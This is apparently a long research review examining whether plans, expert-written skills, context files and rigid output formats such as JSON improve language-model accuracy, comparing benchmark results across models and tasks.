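| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 3.8 |

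The prediction holds on the easier questions, where the gap within the Claude family falls from 25.0 points for the weakest model to 2.9 for the strongest. It fails on the harder questions, where Opus has the largest gap of all. Starace also predicted that planning first would help most on tasks with files to read, but found no reliable evidence that it did.

Three features of the experiment limit its value as evidence about trained reasoning. The most serious is that Starace planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off to control the cost. The argument from training is about models that can make their own plans, and an outside plan may well help a model that isn't allowed to. ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so some of its disadvantage may be unrelated to planning. Finally, the software fault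 removed 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs in one structured harness and 53 in the other. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus is 14.0 points, half the gap in the table.

The two structured harnesses did have the same tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. At Level 2, Haiku scored 26 points lower when it had to write the whole plan first than when a rater could send the work back. Sonnet and Opus scored about the same either way, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with the plan written first. Planning in advance relies on the model's ability to write a good plan and follow it, which would explain why Haiku, the weakest model, did so much worse.

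Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, found the opposite pattern when strong models wrote harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks were four sets of questions about what the characters in a story believe or want. In each run, a builder model got 195 labelled examples, wrote and revised a harness, and submitted it for a test on 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% on its own, 76.3% on average over 57 runs, and 91.2% with the best harness.

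Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model that scored 76.1% without help. It gained 11.0 points on average, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 26.2 with the same builders. Gemini's accuracy fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and question set, mostly where it was already doing well, while GPT-5.4-mini's never fell. Qian and colleagues attribute the pattern to headroom, the distance between what a task demands and what the model can do. They measure headroom as the share of questions the model gets wrong by itself, and it correlated with gain at 0.75.

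Some of that correlation is arithmetic, as it was with N-Queens, because a high starting score leaves little to gain. A bigger problem is that much of the gain came from ordinary code, which many harnesses used to answer questions directly. The more questions the code answered, the higher the accuracy. In one run, code answered every question and the harness scored 87.9%. Harnesses that forced the model to reason step by step scored only 0.7 points higher than those that didn't. The study is good evidence that strong models can find rules hidden in a set of questions, but poor evidence that structure helps weak models reason better.

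### Able enough and hard enough

The results point in different directions, as this table of average changes shows. Two of the rows come from experiments described earlier.

| Study | Structure | Less capable models | More capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cognitive Foundations* | Phased guidance | −3.6 points | +5.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Constraints and checks for N-Queens | +59.5 points | +38.6 points |
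| Meincke and colleagues | "Think step by step" | +4.4 to +13.5 points | −3.3 to +3.1 points |
| Singh | Commitment | +0.21 out of 10 | −0.63 out of 10 |
| Singh | Separation | −0.40 out of 10 | +0.31 out of 10 |
| Starace, Level 2 | Planner-then-executor instead of ReAct | −6.9 points (Haiku) | +26.6 points (Opus) |
| Qian and colleagues | Whole harness | +26.2 points | +11.0 points |

One way to reconcile them is to suppose that structure helps only when the model is able enough to use it and the task is hard enough to need it. A weak model would lose accuracy because following the structure is itself demanding, while a strong model would gain nothing on an easy task because it already gets the answer. The benefit would be largest for models that can follow the structure but can't reliably solve the task without it. As models improved, the benefit would shift to harder tasks rather than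 disappear.

The Claude models in Starace's experiment fit this well. At Level 2, the best harness removed 28% of the errors that Haiku made with ReAct, 46% of Sonnet's and 63% of Opus's. Counting the faulty runs as wrong lowers the shares to 16%, 20% and 32% but doesn't change the order. At Level 1, where Opus already scored 83.0% with ReAct, its best harness added only 0.6 points. Cázares's results support the other half of the idea. A long prompt full of rules made Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason before it answers, call every implication false.

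GPT-5.5 fits this reconciliation less well. It still got almost a quarter of the Level 2 questions wrong with ReAct, and its best harness removed only 25% of those errors, a smaller share than Haiku's did. Perhaps GPT-5.5 already plans as well as the harness does, or its remaining errors come from facts it couldn't find. The reconciliation doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, which have opposite implications for anyone deciding whether to write out a plan.

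Singh's results are a more serious problem for the view that ability and difficulty fully explain the effect. The two models scored almost the same without added instructions, so they were about equally able at the task and had about the same room to improve, yet the same instructions moved their scores in opposite directions. Singh also found no link between the size of this reversal and the difficulty of the question. Ability and difficulty may both matter, but the kind of structure evidently matters as well.

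If structure fails to help, someone can always say afterward that the model was too weak or the task too easy. The idea can predict results only if researchers first measure how often the model succeeds unaided and how accurately it follows the same structure on problems that are easy for it. None of these studies measured the second.

For a frontier model reviewing a long engineering change, the argument from training is strongest against instructions about how to think. A model such as Fable 5.2 has had far more practice organizing its own work than the prompt writer has had organizing work for a model. An instruction to commit to its premises at the start could also do real damage if one of them changes halfway through. The argument is much weaker against the entry that marks E6 as withdrawn, because the model can't learn that fact from training.

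## Whether the content of a plan matters more than its form

According to the third position, a good plan helps because it gives the model information it lacked, such as the withdrawal of E6, while the numbering, labels and cross-references add little.

Testing whether a plan's content matters more than its form requires comparing the plan with the same content in another form, and perhaps also with irrelevant text of the same length. Comparing results with and without the plan isn't enough, because adding a plan changes the prompt's content, form and length all at once. *Capacity, Not Format* includes a content-matched prose control for output formats, but such controls are rarer in studies of plans.

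### What expert-written skills add

Most of the evidence for the third position comes from skills. Besides its written instructions, a skill can include scripts, templates and reference documents.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much skills help on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. A program checks every answer. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, and ran each task three times with expert-written skills and three times without, keeping other conditions the same.

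The benchmark also had safeguards meant to keep the skills from giving away the answers. Contributors had to draw on public repositories or their own earlier work instead of writing skills for the benchmark. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to find it. An automatic check rejected skills that contained expected outputs, task-specific filenames, or commands copied from the reference solution.

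The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. To allow for differences in headroom, Li and colleagues also report the normalised gain:

normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) ÷ (100% − pass rate without)

For example, the skills raised GPT-5.5's score in OpenAI's Codex harness from 46.8% to 66.5%. This removed 37% of its failures (19.7 of a possible 53.2 points).

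The differences between fields are roughly what the third position predicts. Pass rates rose by 28.8 points on natural-science tasks, but by only 11.6 on software engineering and 9.7 on mathematics, two fields that models' training already covers well. One task was to identify stations at risk of flooding using US streamflow records. Without the skill, agents made up their own thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the standard method, which uses the log-Pearson type III distribution, and gave the function calls for it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. A single sentence naming the method might have achieved much of that gain.

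The average gain of 16.6 points overstates how much skills help in general, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale where public skills average 6.2. Some of the gain also came from code. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found that one recurring reason was a ready-made script with suitable settings. Such a script does work that the model would have to do itself if it had only a written plan.

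Long skills helped least, adding only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest documentation, compared with 19.0 on the quarter of tasks with the shortest. This difference may not be due to form, because the long and short skills belonged to different tasks. The experiment also kept only 8,000 tokens of the agent's history and dropped the oldest turns first, so a long skill may not have fit.

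### Ruling out the extra text

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain might come from a longer prompt, and they call for controls of matching length. Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *SkillCenter*, giving four models three irrelevant skills as a placebo. On ordinary programming and data tasks, the placebo never produced a real gain, and it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate from 87% to 84%. Skills chosen by keyword search did no better than the placebo.

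In a second test, each task depended on an arbitrary rule, such as an invented checksum, that only one skill explained. All four models scored between 72% and 100% with that skill and 0% without it, whether or not they were given the placebo, so the extra length didn't cause the improvement. But Sha and colleagues built this contrast into the test by using rules nobody could guess, and they didn't try presenting a rule in more than one way.

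A placebo for testing a skill has to come from an unrelated activity, because even vague advice about the same activity can bring out what a model has already learned. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested a skill for news writing against a placebo of general advice on news writing, with none of the rules under test. One model, Nemotron, wrote amounts of money in the form the test looked for in 11 of 42 briefs with the placebo, and in only one without it.

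### When models write the skills

The format of a skill probably explains little of its benefit, because skills that models wrote for themselves had the same format and did not help. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their combinations. In one session, the model wrote skills for a task without solving it. In a fresh session, it attempted the task with only those skills available. Scores were lower than with no skill at all, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

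This seems to fit the third position, since a model can only write down what it already knows or can find in the task's files, but the records of the runs make that interpretation less convincing. In 10 of the 12 GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the new skills in the second session. An unopened file can neither teach nor mislead the agent, so the cause of the drop in such runs is unclear. In one Opus run, the agent used up the session writing the skill before it produced an answer.

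In the best example of harmful content, a self-written skill stated emphatically that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. This example also has a problem, because a change to the checking program ten days after the runs made it accept the millimetre interpretation as well.

Models can write much better skills when they can learn from attempts. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts from a template with no guidance about the task. It runs the task, reads the record of what went wrong, writes one or two revised skills and tests them. A separate reviewer rejects revisions that change nothing substantial or that the agent never opens. The agent can revise each skill up to four times. Before it starts on the skills, it uses the same procedure to improve its own instructions for improving them.

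Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness. They count a run as a pass if it earns any credit, so these figures aren't comparable with the ones above, which use stricter scoring.

| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Written by the model before any attempt | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
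| Written by experts | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its improved instructions | 60.7% |

The same model wrote the skills in the first and last rows, in the same format. The main difference is that it wrote those in the last row after seeing the results of its attempts. This is good evidence that self-written skills usually fail because they lack information, although the process for the last row also used far more computation and a reviewer.

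Some of that information was probably about what the checking program would accept. An engineering team reviewing a new radio has no such program to practise on. The expert-written skills were also still well ahead in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). Perhaps trial and error is a poor way to discover what a specialist in those fields knows. Skill∞ had its largest lead in mathematics (92.0% against 40.0%), but that group had only five tasks.

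### The same knowledge in different layouts

All of these comparisons change what the model knows. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing only the layout.

Chen and colleagues had a model make two versions of the skills for each of 82 SkillsBench tasks. The model first merged the instructions into one flat file, then reorganised that file into a short main file with links to supporting files, which the agent could open when it needed them. Making the second version from the first, instead of making both from the original, reduced the risk that their content would differ. Programs checked that nothing important was missing. GPT-5.4 also checked the versions against a list of criteria and flagged 3 of 968 items, all of which human reviewers then accepted.

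GPT-5.4 then attempted each task five times with each version and five times with no skill.

| Version | Passes out of 410 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 119 | 29.0% |
| One flat file | 172 | 42.0% |
| Linked files | 189 | 46.1% |

The linked files produced 17 more passes than the flat file, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. The margin of error is 6.0 points, so the true effect could range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10. The linked files did better on 23 tasks and worse on 15, with 44 ties. If the layout made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

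There is much stronger evidence that layout changed how the agent worked. With linked files, the agent used an average of 3.85 different parts of the skill per run, compared with 1.18 with the flat file. It also went back to them more often while checking and repairing its work, whereas with the flat file it did most of its reading near the start.

This extra reading helped most on tasks that the agent could test while working. On tasks scored with code and security tests, the pass rate rose by 20 points. In one of the clearest cases, the agent had to reproduce the code for a research paper. It failed all five attempts with the flat file and passed all five with the linked files, which led it to a reference document and then to a test it could run.

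On tasks requiring a number within a narrow tolerance, the pass rate fell by 11.4 points, and on eight media-processing tasks it fell by 12.5 points. On a task to find an exoplanet's orbital period, passes fell from five to three. The agent read and used the linked references, but in one failed run it submitted 2.80 when the correct answer was 5.36. Chen and colleagues suggest that spreading exact limits over several files makes it easier to miss one. This is only a hypothesis, because they singled out these groups for their strong results. If it is right, it matters for the river-gauge review, where the verdict depends on a difference of three degrees.

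SkillJuror tests the effect of dividing text among files. The structure in that review is different, because it labels claims as verified or withdrawn and states what depends on what. The linked version's main file also had to explain when or why to open each supporting file. That is advice about how to work, so even if the four-point gain is real, it might not come from layout alone.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, tested something closer to numbered steps. For 30 SkillsBench tasks, they summarised each skill's content and rewrote it from the summary in several versions, including general principles and a step-by-step checklist. Each model attempted each task five times per version. The table compares the effect of having a skill with the effect of changing its form, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

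| Study and model | Skill instead of none | Change of form | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | +12.9 | Linked files instead of one flat file | +4.1 (−1.9 to +10.1) |
| Xu and Wu, GPT-5.5 | +26.7 to +36.0 | Checklist instead of principles | +0.7 (−10.0 to +12.0) |
| Xu and Wu, DeepSeek V4-Flash | +18.0 to +26.0 | Checklist instead of principles | −6.7 (−14.7 to +0.7) |

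Adding a worked example to a third version of intermediate detail also made almost no difference (+0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and +1.3 for DeepSeek).

The table supports the third position, but the comparison is unfair. SkillsBench accepts only tasks on which skills help, so having a skill was bound to have a large effect, but nobody selected the tasks for sensitivity to layout. Xu and Wu also estimate that they could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points. A benefit of four or five points would be useful in a long engineering review, but neither study could have confirmed it or ruled it out.

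Two other experiments also found small effects. *Group of Skills* (2026) presented the same skill texts to GPT-5.4 in a fixed format on all 87 SkillsBench tasks, which raised the average score by 1.5 points. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) gave agents records of what their tools had returned in trial runs. Rewriting those records as summaries or usage instructions of the same length changed accuracy by at most a quarter of a point, with margins of error between two and three points. Replacing the records with documentation the agents already had lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for one model and 3.0 for another. New information evidently mattered more than its wording, at least for notes about tools.

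### Cases where form seems to matter

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) gave agents the same recorded actions either as a flat log or grouped under subgoals, and the grouped version worked better. A supporter of the third position could reply that the grouping helped by adding content, because the subgoals include information about what the actions were for, which an agent given the flat log has to work out.

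That reply is reasonable, but someone could use it against almost any result in favour of structure. The third position is testable only if its supporters decide in advance what counts as content. If dependencies and changes of status count, as they do in the river-gauge example, only the identifiers, the line breaks and the order are form. Supporters could then accept the advice to write all the dependencies down, and would dispute only that a list does this better than paragraphs.

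Explicit markup can also make answers worse when the content stays the same. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026), a model wrote answers for business bids using a file of notes about each bid. A judge found that 23 of 31 answers properly addressed the question when the notes were in prose, but only 15 of 31 did when the notes were in nested XML, a notation that wraps each item in labelled tags. The XML put the organisation requesting the bid in a prominent tag near the top, and more than twice as many faulty answers began by restating that organisation's requirements as with the prose notes. With 31 answers in each group, chance could account for some of the difference, but the change in the opening sentences suggests that the tags had an effect.

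There may be no general rule about form, since the same form can help in one setting and hurt in another. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared prose, plain text, tables and Markdown. Prose came first or tied for first in two of the five combinations of model and prompt length that the paper uses as illustrations, although both of the paper's preregistered predictions had ranked it last. Plain text was best in one combination and worst in another. Some of these differences had little to do with how well the model understood the prompt. In three out of four of its wrong answers on the longest Markdown prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 said it lacked enough information, so a format could score better just by making the model less likely to decline.

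### Files that describe a whole repository

If knowledge is what matters, a file of information about a project should help an agent work on it. Software teams often keep such a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the project's repository (the folder that holds its code). It typically describes the code, the tools and the team's conventions. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one.

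*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these context files help agents fix bugs and add features. The researchers used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects, which had no context files, and 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. They tested four models, each in a harness designed for it, including GPT-5.2 in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

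Neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect on success:

- Files written by a model lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others. They raised costs by 20% and 23%.
- Files written by the developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 points and raised costs by up to 19%.

Costs rose because the agents mostly followed the instructions and so ran more tests and searched more files. GPT-5.2 also did up to 22% more reasoning. Most of the instruction files contained an overview of the code, but agents with an overview took just as long to reach the files they needed to change.

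These results weaken the third position less than they first appear to. A model-written overview of a repository contains only information from the repository, which the agent can read for itself. Developers know things that the code doesn't show, and their files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to include only requirements that the repository doesn't already state, such as unusual conventions.

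A smaller study by Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, looked at why the files don't help more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times under each condition. Sonnet passed 55.6% of the time with the developers' file in the prompt and 53.3% without it. GPT-5.5 passed 56.9% with it and 58.8% without. The study would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time, so these averages don't rule out a useful benefit.

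Khatri analyzed the failures and found that in the attempts that came closest to passing, the agents had made mistakes in design or in the details of the code that nothing in the context file would have prevented. One file did contain a useful warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in the prompt, Sonnet ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt on average, down from 3.67, though it didn't solve more tasks.

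A defender of written plans could reply that these files are generic. Developers write them to cover every task anyone might do in the repository, so most of the text is irrelevant to any one task. Khatri limits the conclusion to such files and leaves open whether a file written for a single task would help.

One of the near misses suggests that content might matter more than form. The task required code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after the token has failed. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice, not missing knowledge. But a colleague who knew what the team wanted could have prevented the mistake with one sentence, in any format. That sentence could easily be included in a plan for the task but would be unlikely to appear in a guide to the whole repository.

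## What rigid output formats do to reasoning

A required output format can interrupt a model's reasoning because the model has to write it, whereas it only reads a layout in the prompt. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the river-gauge team asks for the review of C1 as JSON, with a "verdict" field followed by a "reasons" field. A model that doesn't reason before answering has to write "pass" or "fail" before it has added 2.5 and 3.5, and nothing it then writes under "reasons" can change the verdict. If "reasons" came first, the model could work out the 58 °C before giving its verdict.

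*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) asked models the same questions with two prompts, one requesting the answer first and the other the reasoning first, and found that the answers were inconsistent. *Capacity, Not Format* tested GPT-4o on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model scored 56.3% when it could write freely and 17.0% when the prompt allowed only a JSON object containing the answer. Adding a reasoning field before the answer raised the score to 58.7%. Both of these restricted formats were JSON, so the loss came from the missing reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 lost nothing with the answer-only format, perhaps because they wrote out some reasoning anyway.

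### The format tax

The debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which found that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Will Kurt replied with tests on the same datasets and found that structured output helped. He blamed the earlier result on prompts that weren't comparable across formats, according to *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

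Lee and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Every format put a reasoning section before the answer, and the models' hidden reasoning was turned off. Averaged over the three tasks, requesting a format lowered the scores of the six open-weight models by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. GPT-5-nano, an older closed model, lost 5.2 points. Three newer closed models (Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. These are all small, cheap models, so the study didn't test frontier models directly.

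Software can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. Lee and colleagues attribute an average loss of 3.9 points in the open-weight models to the request alone and only 1.6 more to enforcement. Verma (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. If Verma is right, these losses have even less to do with structure in a prompt, because enforcement happens outside the prompt.

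Two methods of separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the loss. In the first, the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second pass. This significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worsened them for two. The second, turning on hidden reasoning, improved 43 combinations but worsened 11. On mathematics, Qwen3-32B lost an average of 7 points with neither method and about zero with hidden reasoning, and it gained 2 points with two passes.

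Formats sometimes helped. GPT-5.4-nano gained 7 to 14 points on the logic puzzles, which require satisfying many constraints at once, as in an engineering review. Lee and colleagues read samples of the puzzles it solved only with a format and found that most of its free-form failures were real reasoning errors. They suggest that the template helped the model carry constraints from one step to the next. A simpler explanation is that a required reasoning field makes a model reason more when its hidden reasoning is off. This happened with Olmo 3.1 32B, which guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its free-form puzzle answers.

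### The same instructions without the JSON

*Capacity, Not Format* used three prompts on the 100 MATH problems to separate the effect of JSON from that of the instructions in a long schema. The first prompt, at 82 characters, asked the model to think step by step. The JSON prompt, at 1,774 characters, required fields for the known values, the approach, possible pitfalls, every step of the solution and a final check, with the answer last. The prose prompt, at 1,280 characters, asked for the same analysis in labelled sections of ordinary text. The scores are averages over three runs.

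| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet and Haiku did equally well with the short prompt, but only Haiku did badly with JSON. People whose service tiers give them different models could therefore draw opposite conclusions about JSON.

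Much of Haiku's drop came from the test's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Of Haiku's 100 JSON answers, 49 hit that limit, and 45 of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its score with the short prompt. Token limits can greatly reduce accuracy even without a format rule. Verma reports that Qwen3-8B scored 93.18% on simple math problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 0.08% with eight.

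The 84.0% is also higher than Haiku's 80.7% with the prose prompt, though nobody repeated the prose test with the higher limit. The 28-point gap between prose and JSON is therefore poor evidence that JSON disrupts Haiku's reasoning. GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence, because none of its answers hit the limit and raising it increased the JSON score only from 34% to 36%.

According to the paper, writing valid JSON uses capacity that the model also needs for the mathematics, which hurts only models with little to spare. Scores did fall as the schema grew. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% when it wrote freely, 58.3% with one reasoning field, 47.1% with a list of steps and 36.3% with the full schema. But the larger schemas also required more content, and the prose prompt alone lowered this model's score by almost 9 points.

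Sonnet's result is less secure than the table suggests. When the full JSON test was repeated later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores with the short prompt and the simpler schemas stayed the same. The paper attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service. That is possible, but Sonnet may also have had less capacity to spare than the first runs implied, which would explain why only its score on the most demanding format changed.

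### Delaying the format

In the paper's next test, models had to solve each problem in ordinary language, then convert the solution to JSON at the end of the same answer. With this delayed formatting, Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. GPT-4o scored 58.3%, above its 53.0% with the short prompt.

The delay isn't the only possible cause of the recovery, because the final JSON also had only three main fields, far fewer than the full schema. Haiku had scored 86.0% with a similarly simple schema and no delay, so the simpler schema could explain its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points higher with the delay than with the simple schema alone, which suggests the delay helped, although those scores come from separate runs. The two-pass experiment by Lee and colleagues is stronger evidence for reasoning first because it kept the same target formats.

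### Seven problems out of 133

The only result for a model near the frontier comes from Claude Opus 4.7. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it answered 128 correctly (96.2%) with the short prompt and 121 (91.0%) with JSON. It solved ten problems only with the short prompt and three only with JSON. If the format made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

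The same comparison on 198 graduate-level science questions also favoured the short prompt, by 17 questions to 9. Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but *Capacity, Not Format* calls that analysis exploratory. A third test, with 500 very hard problems, split 41 to 40, and including it raises the p-value to 0.17. The paper leaves it out of the pool because Opus failed most of the problems with either prompt. That exclusion is reasonable, but the smaller p-value depends on it.

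These results give reason to doubt that strong models are unaffected by format rules, but they are too weak to establish a five-point effect. They are even weaker evidence about current models, because the gap on AIME shrank to about three problems with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for hidden reasoning. The strongest models now always have that reasoning available.

### Formats that made little difference

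Yuan and colleagues found no effect of format on GPT-4o in "43 out of 48 scenarios". The 48 scenarios are 24 experiments, each counted twice, at significance thresholds of 5% and 10%. The researchers ran one experiment for each pairing of eight tasks with JSON, XML or YAML (another notation for labelled data).

Two of the 24 pairings showed an effect at the 5% threshold and three at 10%, about as many as chance would produce if format never mattered. In those three, JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5% and YAML lowered it on a coding task from 83.1% to 79.1%, but YAML raised it on a word puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%. The study is good evidence against a large, general loss, but it can't rule out smaller ones. On a set of questions about running computer systems, accuracy was 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON, and this still counted as no effect. The formats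 were also simple, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o.

More elaborate schemas can be harmless too. *Prove What You Can* (2026) had five models record their goals, derivations and verdicts for logic problems in a schema. Each part of the schema began with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of that of ordinary step-by-step answers on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

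The names of fields matter as well as their order. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) changed only the field names in a fixed schema and found that this could substantially raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model and task. A field called "verification", for example, could act as an instruction to check the work. Some of the effects that researchers attribute to JSON may therefore come from the field names.

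### A plan written as JSON

In most of these studies, the format applies to the final answer. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a plan instead. The paper's system turns an astronomer's question into a database query. For harder questions, the model first writes a plan, then uses it to write the query. The researchers compared free-text plans with JSON plans, where each step was a string of ordinary text in a list.

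The table shows how often the query returned exactly the right rows and how often it returned all the right columns. Each cell gives the score with a free-text plan first, then the score with a JSON plan.

| Model | Rows, medium | Rows, hard | Columns, medium | Columns, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% → 30% | 40% → 38% | 81% → 88% | 30% → 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% → 50% | 37% → 34% | 80% → 84% | 31% → 28% |
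| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% → 30% | 59% → 58% | 72% → 70% | 31% → 28% |

The largest change is Opus's 14-point drop on medium queries. There were only ten medium queries and ten hard ones, so this is a loss of between one and two queries. Estévez and colleagues found the drop statistically significant, but their test compares repeated runs on the same ten queries. It shows that the loss wasn't random variation between runs, but gives little evidence about whether it would appear on other queries. They conclude that JSON plans brought no significant improvement overall, though some runs had fewer execution errors. Numbering the steps of a plan evidently doesn't reliably improve the later stage that reads it.

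### A method inside a longer prompt

An instruction can make a model answer early even without a schema. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) uses a question about someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In an earlier experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this wrong every time with a prompt that only gave it a role. When the prompt also told it to go through the situation, task, action and result (the STAR method), it was right in 17 of 20 trials. STAR contains no facts about cars, so this is a small but clear case of structure helping a model use an ability it already had.

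Jo then tested Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials of a follow-up check that used a ten-line prompt built around STAR. When the same method was included in an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before reasoning. In one response from a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, noticed that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. But in the 20 trials that all failed, the model never mentioned that the car had to be there, so something may have suppressed the reasoning altogether. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and told the model to act as a job candidate. Jo didn't remove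 these instructions one at a time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of conflicting advice. It also used only one question, with hidden reasoning off, and had no Sonnet 4.6 trials without STAR.

### What follows for structure in the prompt

The prompt can still label E6 as withdrawn or state that C1 depends on R2 and E7. The risk comes from asking the model to answer in the same structure. The full schema from *Capacity, Not Format* has seven fields per step, so a review with 200 constraints and one step for each would need 1,400 entries, most of them useless to the engineers. It is safer to ask for a free-form review followed by a short table of verdicts.

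The order of the fields should matter less for a frontier model, because it does its hidden reasoning before writing any of them. Lee and colleagues found that at most about 3% of the sentences in their models' hidden reasoning mentioned the format, even when the prompt demanded one. Their models were open-weight and had at most 32 billion parameters, but there is no obvious reason why the format would interfere more with a stronger model's reasoning.

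Output rules also make some of the earlier evidence about structured prompts harder to interpret. The fixed answer format contributed only a little to the gain on N-Queens, but nobody measured the effect of the answer format in the phased guidance of *Cognitive Foundations*. It could have hidden part of the benefit for the strongest models or caused part of the loss for the weakest.

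## Long chains of references and changing evidence

A layout that makes no difference in a review of three or four steps could matter in a long one, where the verdict depends on figures the model looked up much earlier and some of those figures have since changed. That depends on why models fail at such tasks. A written plan might help if they lose track of the order of work or never find the right order, but it would not prevent occasional slips in steps they already know how to do.

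### How small errors add up

Checking C1 in the river-gauge review takes nine operations: five lookups (E2, E3, E4, E5 and E7) and four calculations (two additions, a multiplication and a comparison). Suppose a model gets each operation right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting all nine right is 0.99^9, or about 91%. Over 100 operations, the chance falls to 0.99^100, or about 37%.

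Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation around to find how long a task can be before the chance of a perfect run falls to a chosen level s. If p is the accuracy per step, the length is

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a 69-step task. Raising accuracy to 99.9% increases that length tenfold, to 693 steps, though a gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show up in a test of single steps.

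A long review is made up of many short chains, though. Two hundred constraints like C1 would take 1,800 operations. At 99.9% accuracy per operation, the model would get any one verdict right 99% of the time, but it would get all 200 right only 17% of the time. The first figure is good enough for an engineer who rechecks the doubtful verdicts, but one who signs off the whole review needs the second to be much higher.

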